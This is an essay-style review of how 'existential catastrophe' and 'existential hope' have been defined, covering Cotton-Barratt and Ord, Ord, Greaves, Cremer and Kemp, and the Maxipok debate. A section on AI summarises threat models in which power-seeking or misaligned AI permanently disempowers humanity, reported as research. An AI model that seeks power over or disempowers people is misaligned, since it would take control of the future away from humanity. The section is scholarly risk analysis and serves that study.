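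It may still be useful to have a name for the strategy. One LessWrong commenter doubted that existential eucatastrophes exist at all if every civilisation that survives will reach technological maturity and spread through space anyway. The commenter thought the main chance to influence the future would come with the creation of AI, and that people should then cooperate and settle for a good enough outcome instead of each pursuing "personal eucatastrophes". Someone replied that whether there is a long future does matter most, but that thinking about risks may draw too much attention to strategies that address them directly, when it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state". Nobody in the thread offered evidence for this claim about how people plan. The case for hope as a separate aim is stronger when survival is not in question, and *Better Futures* accordingly separates the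 probability of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do.

### The choice of "hope"

Cotton-Barratt explains in the comments on his post that English has no word for the chance of a good thing. Earlier drafts of the paper used only "existential eucatastrophe", until somebody pointed out that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it was bad. A reader objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, not of existential risk. Cotton-Barratt hadn't noticed this, but didn't think it was enough reason to abandon the term.

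Readers proposed "astronomical benefits", "existential reward", "existential opportunity" and "existential potentiality", and one of them complained that "existential profit" and "existential gain" sounded mercantile. Cotton-Barratt liked the connotations of "existential dream", but he wanted a counterpart to risk, and a dream can't be increased or decreased. People were still looking for a replacement for "eucatastrophe" years later. The EA Forum's page on *Flourishing futures* lists a contest for a new term that David Manheim announced in February 2022.

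In the post, Cotton-Barratt asked whether increasing existential hope could be a useful cause for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Besides better governance, he suggested a change in values that would make it normal to care about avoiding suffering. He compared the idea with philosopher Nick Beckstead's concept of a trajectory change, a lasting change in how the world develops. It is extremely hard to tell when a trajectory has changed, since we don't know what the long-term future would have been, but he thought we could have a much better idea of expectations.

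The replies soon moved away from probabilities. One reader had "x-dreams" of worldwide veganism, drought-resistant crops and an end to secret bank accounts. Another described "x-hopes" as success criteria for the effective altruism movement. These are mostly things the readers wanted, and few readers tried to show that they would greatly increase the expected value of the future.

### From a probability to an attitude

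In a December 2018 blog post, *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Sandberg defines existential hope as the chance that things turn out much better than expected. He then uses Jayne Waterworth's book *A Philosophical Analysis of Hope* to analyse it as a state of mind. According to Waterworth, people who hope for something think of it as possible but uncertain, desire it, want that desire to be satisfied, and take an anticipatory stance towards it. She distinguishes hope "because of reality", where we have some idea of how what we hope for could happen, from hope "in spite of reality", where it is merely possible. Sandberg might have the first kind of hope about fixing climate change and the second about one day resurrecting the dead. He thinks hope for an existential eucatastrophe can be of the first kind, because humanity has improved its situation enormously before and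 no known law of nature dooms it.

Hope in this sense can vary independently of the probability. One resistance fighter may be full of hope when the chance of escape is 1%, while another despairs when it is 50%. Sandberg also distinguishes hope from optimism, since a person may see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get us through. He cites psychological research in which hope, understood as confidence in finding ways to reach one's goals, predicted law students' achievement while optimism did not. If this held for whole societies, more hope might also raise the probability of a good future, but a study of law students is weak evidence for that.

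One of Sandberg's reasons for hope is that we may discover facts that greatly expand the value of our future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, so such a discovery should be treated like the discovery of a comet. Learning that the future was always more promising than we thought is good news, but it is a eucatastrophe only if the discovery itself makes a much better future more likely.

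The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has supported work on nanotechnology and other emerging technologies since 1986, has done the most to spread the term. Moore (2018) reported the launch of ExistentialHope.com. Its founder, Allison Duettmann of the institute, named the site after Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper and wanted to replace fatalism with an "intelligent optimism" that sublime futures are within our reach. Readers had worried in 2015 that the term would be confused with existentialism, and one of the site's 24 pages of resources, "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", linked the two by including works by Nietzsche and Sartre.

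The institute's own descriptions present existential hope sometimes as an attitude and sometimes as a vision. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, which introduces the project's newsletter, defines it as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes. *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a forum post by someone redesigning the website, treats it as a feeling. Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* treats it as a vision, calling the programme a "North Star" for mapping the futures worth aiming for. So does *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, in which elte (2025) wanted images of good futures that would stick in people's minds as easily as *1984* or *Black Mirror*. The original meaning hasn't disappeared, since Manheim used definition (iv) in Foresight Institute's *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic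 Stability*, a talk on the institute's radio channel.

Skoglund and elteerkers, who runs the programme, acknowledge that it uses the term much more broadly than the paper does. The programme gives cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as examples of possible eucatastrophes, and sets no threshold for how much expected value they must add. Fusion would not obviously qualify under the test that Cotton-Barratt applied to whole brain emulation, since a surviving civilisation would probably develop it eventually.

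Skoglund and elteerkers present their arguments for hopeful visions as personal opinions. Such visions might help people decide what to aim for, and might win over technology enthusiasts who dislike talk of risk. But the visions might also encourage those enthusiasts to go faster without much regard for safety, and attempts to build utopias have a bad record. Utopias are also hard to describe attractively. Skoglund and elteerkers repeat Holden Karnofsky's observation that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

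SJ Beard, a philosopher at CSER, is even warier of utopias. Beard (2025), in *Existential Hope*, includes a chapter called "Utopia is a Dangerous Place" and argues that people need to overcome their sense of individual powerlessness and face global threats together. Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, explains that Beard's hope comes from courage, curiosity and compassion rather than a cheerful disposition, so in the book it is an attitude. However, a talk by Beard at CSER was about existential hope as a "possibility", namely that humanity may be the first species able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*, a first-person profile, combines the two senses in the phrase hope "in the possibility of" safe, joyous and inclusive futures.

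Beard's possibility is closer to what Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean than a vision of utopia would be, but it has no threshold and needn't involve a large rise in expected value. Its content also differs, because Beard hopes in the talk that humanity will avoid destroying itself, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would mostly call that a reduction in existential risk.

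## Potential or expected value: later definitions, critics and AI risk

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining existential catastrophe by expected value in 2015, but Ord (2020) returned to the older idea of potential in *The precipice*, where he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Humanity loses its potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures, such as a world without people, a permanently collapsed civilisation or a lasting dystopia. Greaves regards this definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it destroys humanity's potential anyway, and he intends the loss to be permanent, although he doesn't state this in the definition.

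Ord's book deals with Example B, the world dictatorship with a slight chance of escape. He counts a loss of potential as an existential catastrophe if very little potential is left, even if there is a remote chance of recovery. Something that merely froze civilisation at its present level could qualify too. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but may be catastrophic in the long term. He doesn't say how little potential must be left, and he deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines that potential.

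### Three readings of "potential"

On the simplest reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. The takeover in Example B leaves that value unchanged. Greaves makes this objection with a regime that has about a 1% chance of falling. She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. If you skip a party, you may still meet the soulmate you would have met there, and even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly. To exclude such far-fetched futures, we have to decide how probable a future must be to count. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already remarked in 2015 that "potential" in Bostrom's definition needs assumptions about probabilities.

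This reading would also rule out existential eucatastrophes. Presumably a future that was impossible yesterday can't become possible today, so the value of the best possible future can fall but never rise.

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's LessWrong announcement mentioned researcher Daniel Dewey's suggestion that existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available to us. The commenter thought that any objective count of options would end up counting possible arrangements of particles, which we don't care about.

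A second reading, which Ord considers in a note, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. Suppose a dictator takes over. If "humanity" includes the dictator, the best course of action includes abdicating and restoring everyone's freedom, so the takeover hardly reduces humanity's potential. Ord could reply that "humanity" means only the people under the regime, who can do almost nothing, but he would then need a rule for whose choices count.

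The second reading distinguishes losing potential from wasting it, which plain expected value does not. Suppose people grow complacent, and the probability of a future worth 100 falls from 80% to 20%, although they could still bring it about if they tried. The expected value has fallen by 75%, but in ordinary English these people still have their potential and are wasting it.

Greaves concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so. The example of the complacent civilisation shows that this recommendation about how to use the word changes its ordinary meaning. It is still reasonable if the purpose is to identify events worth preventing, because a fall in expected value from 80 to 20 is as great a loss through complacency as through a coup.

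### Disempowerment by AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adopts Ord's definition, which matters only to the last of his argument's six steps. The first five lead to the claim that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He initially gave the whole argument a probability of about 5% and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

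The sixth step needs its own defence because losing power and losing a good future are different things. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. Greaves points out that even if AI systems without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, since the systems might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies the long-term future, describes the opposite case. A misaligned AI might preserve *Homo sapiens*, as we have preserved giant pandas, but create a future of almost no value, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Both verdicts hold whether we use expected value or Ord's "potential".

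Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a more descriptive approach. They list three endpoints that AI might lead to:

- human extinction, when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive;
- irreversible civilisational collapse, when people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilisation;
- permanent human disempowerment, when people may be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the future, along with any realistic way to regain it.

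An endpoint must actually happen, so a low chance of survival does not count as extinction, and a low chance of recovery does not count as irreversible collapse. The risk of reaching an endpoint is a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and a 20% chance of reaching one of the three endpoints if it happens. The catastrophe then contributes 10% × 20% = 2% to the existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe, for example by gradually handing decisions over to machines.

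Under definition (iii), the expected-value definition, the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. Under the endpoint approach, the answer depends on whether a slight chance of escape counts as a "realistic" way to regain influence. Greaves found the same difficulty with the best possible future. The list isn't purely descriptive either. Its definition of collapse refers to humanity's "long-term potential", and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classifying disempowerment as existential involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter. Their list is most useful for investigating how each outcome could come about, which requires different evidence for each.

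### Whose value counts

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, are not satisfied with leaving the term this open. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, on which there is value in exploring ways of being beyond the human, with total utilitarianism, on which the goal is the greatest sum of wellbeing, and strong longtermism, on which effects on the far future often take priority. They treat definition (iii) as a reworking of Bostrom's definition within this approach.

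Cremer and Kemp grant that definition (iii) and Ord's definition are neutral about values in theory, but they object that people interpret them in techno-utopian terms. As evidence they cite *The precipice*, whose last chapter dwells on humanity expanding through space. They also ask why permanently losing agriculture would reduce our potential, since someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a future without industry. This is a fair question to ask of Ord's book, but it doesn't show that the 2015 paper is techno-utopian.

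In one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's cases, humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's account classes this as an existential catastrophe because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Under definition (iii), the classification depends on the values assigned to the possible futures. An event that confined us to this future would be a catastrophe if most of the expected value lay in settling the galaxy, but little would be lost if a fair and sustainable life on Earth is already close to the best we could hope for.

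Readers raised a similar worry in 2015. One thought the new definition relied on something close to utilitarianism, unlike the two older ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord replied that what counts as an existential catastrophe does depend on one's moral framework, "which seems appropriate", but that the definition isn't tied to any particular framework. Another reader objected that, under this definition, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Someone else accepted this, saying that people can still discuss expected value as long as they tell each other what they value.

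The reply succeeds on the question of what is valuable, since definition (iii) can accommodate equality or piety as easily as pleasure, but it is less convincing on how to compare valuable things. Calculating an expected value requires putting whole futures on a single scale and letting a large enough gain in one make up for a loss in another. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could compensate for enslaving people may reject any such scale.

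Cremer and Kemp's stronger objection to neutral wording is that it can hide a researcher's values. Two people who agree that an event would destroy "a large fraction of expected value" may have quite different losses in mind, whereas Bostrom's commitment to technological maturity is at least easy to see and reject. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Ord writes that we will have time to think once we have steered humanity to safety. The same question applies to the "we" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's explanation of value.

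Ord proposes to make humanity safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether our potential is safe before we know what it is. They admit that this problem is less serious for extinction, which most people would agree to avoid, but it becomes serious when protecting humanity requires a trade-off. For example, Bostrom has argued that preventing catastrophe might require extreme surveillance, which some people would accept for the sake of safety and others would regard as a step towards tyranny.

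A purely descriptive definition might avoid these disputes, and Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that it could have advantages. Scientists might find it easier to discuss existential risk without evaluative language, and people with different values might agree on what counts. Greaves doubts that either advantage is decisive. Scientists can study particular scenarios, such as an AI-enforced dictatorship, without deciding how bad they are. And people who agreed on which events are existential catastrophes would still disagree about whether these are terrible.

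Cremer and Kemp likewise want scientists to study the risks of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" wherever that term is sufficient. Cotton-Barratt later followed this advice in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, written with Daniel and Sandberg. The paper classifies extinction risks by how they start, how they become global and how they reach everyone, which requires no theory of value.

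### The threshold and the world government

Finally, Cremer and Kemp object that all these definitions are too vague for rigorous risk assessment. They ask how much expected value an event must destroy, how likely the loss must be to last, and how probable the event must be before it counts as an existential risk. Greaves accepts a vague threshold, which is reasonable if we only want to name a class of events but causes more trouble when people use the class to set priorities.

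Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this principle Maxipok. Forethought tests it on a case called Strong World Government, in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A world government would reduce this to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

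If the future is otherwise worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Forethought divides the change into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the government and 1 means with it. The first part is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, the gain from reducing existential risk. The second is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, the loss from making the surviving future worse. The government therefore reduces expected value by 0.04, but following Maxipok would mean choosing it. It would increase expected value only if it made the surviving future less than 1% worse.

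Forethought criticises Bostrom and doesn't cite the 2015 paper, so applying the case to definition (iii) is an inference, though a straightforward one. Founding the government destroys about 4% of expected value, far less than "a large fraction", so it isn't an existential catastrophe. It also removes the only existential risk in the story. Anyone who used definition (iii) to pursue Maxipok would therefore support the government, even though it lowers expected value, which is what the definition measures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't endorse Maxipok in the paper, and someone who simply maximised expected value would reject the government.

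Maxipok would be safe if such cases couldn't arise. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought calls the stronger claim that nearly all futures fall into one of two clusters, whatever we do, Dichotomy, and considers three arguments for it:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually converge on a nearly ideal one. Forethought answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take care never to find out.
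- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most surviving civilisations come close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still vary enormously on the negative side.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other likely use that a future without it is almost worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this.

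Even if the third argument is right, different groups could divide up space and use their shares differently. If half the resources went to the best use and the rest produced almost nothing, the future would be worth about half the maximum. Maxipok's defenders could instead say that only extinction has permanent effects. Forethought replies that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and reload earlier versions to check that their goals haven't changed.

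Even if futures were dichotomous, the threshold in definition (iii) would still cause problems. Suppose every future is worth either 0 or 100, and an event reduces the probability of a future worth 100 from 80% to 50%. Expected value falls by 37.5%. If an existential catastrophe must destroy at least half of expected value, this event doesn't qualify, even though it raises the probability of a worthless future from 20% to 50%.

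In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling Maxipok "false". He argues that it is a heuristic, so we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use, and that one failure is not enough reason to discard it. He would want practical guidelines for finding something better, and he complains that Forethought suggests alternatives without showing that pursuing them would do more good.

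He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most things that could be locked in and would move us away from the best outcomes would make the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and are therefore existential catastrophes themselves. He admits exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that will use it well and one that won't.

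This makes the disagreement largely empirical. Following Maxipok will seldom be a mistake if lock-ins usually destroy 90% of the future's value, but it will regularly be one if they often destroy only 5%. Neither side has any data, since nobody has observed a permanent lock-in. But in a case like Strong World Government, where someone has already estimated both effects, there is no reason to rely on the heuristic instead of comparing 0.99 with 0.95.

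### Who took up the definition

An early reader on LessWrong advised people to talk about extinction or lost potential by default, and thought they would rarely need the expected-value definition. Most later writers have done this. Greaves observes that most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by potential. Carlsmith uses Ord's wording, Sienicki and Sienicki place their endpoints alongside Bostrom's and Ord's accounts, and Forethought starts from Bostrom's definition. Ord's return to "potential" probably mattered most, because *The precipice* gave later writers a short definition they could use without explaining expected value.

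The 2015 definition has had more influence on people who study the concept itself. Cremer and Kemp quote it as one of three definitions they criticise, and Greaves's preferred definition refines it. Forethought cites Greaves and also measures priorities by expected value, but with a far lower threshold. It wants people who care about the long term to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The world government would change it by about 4%, so it qualifies.
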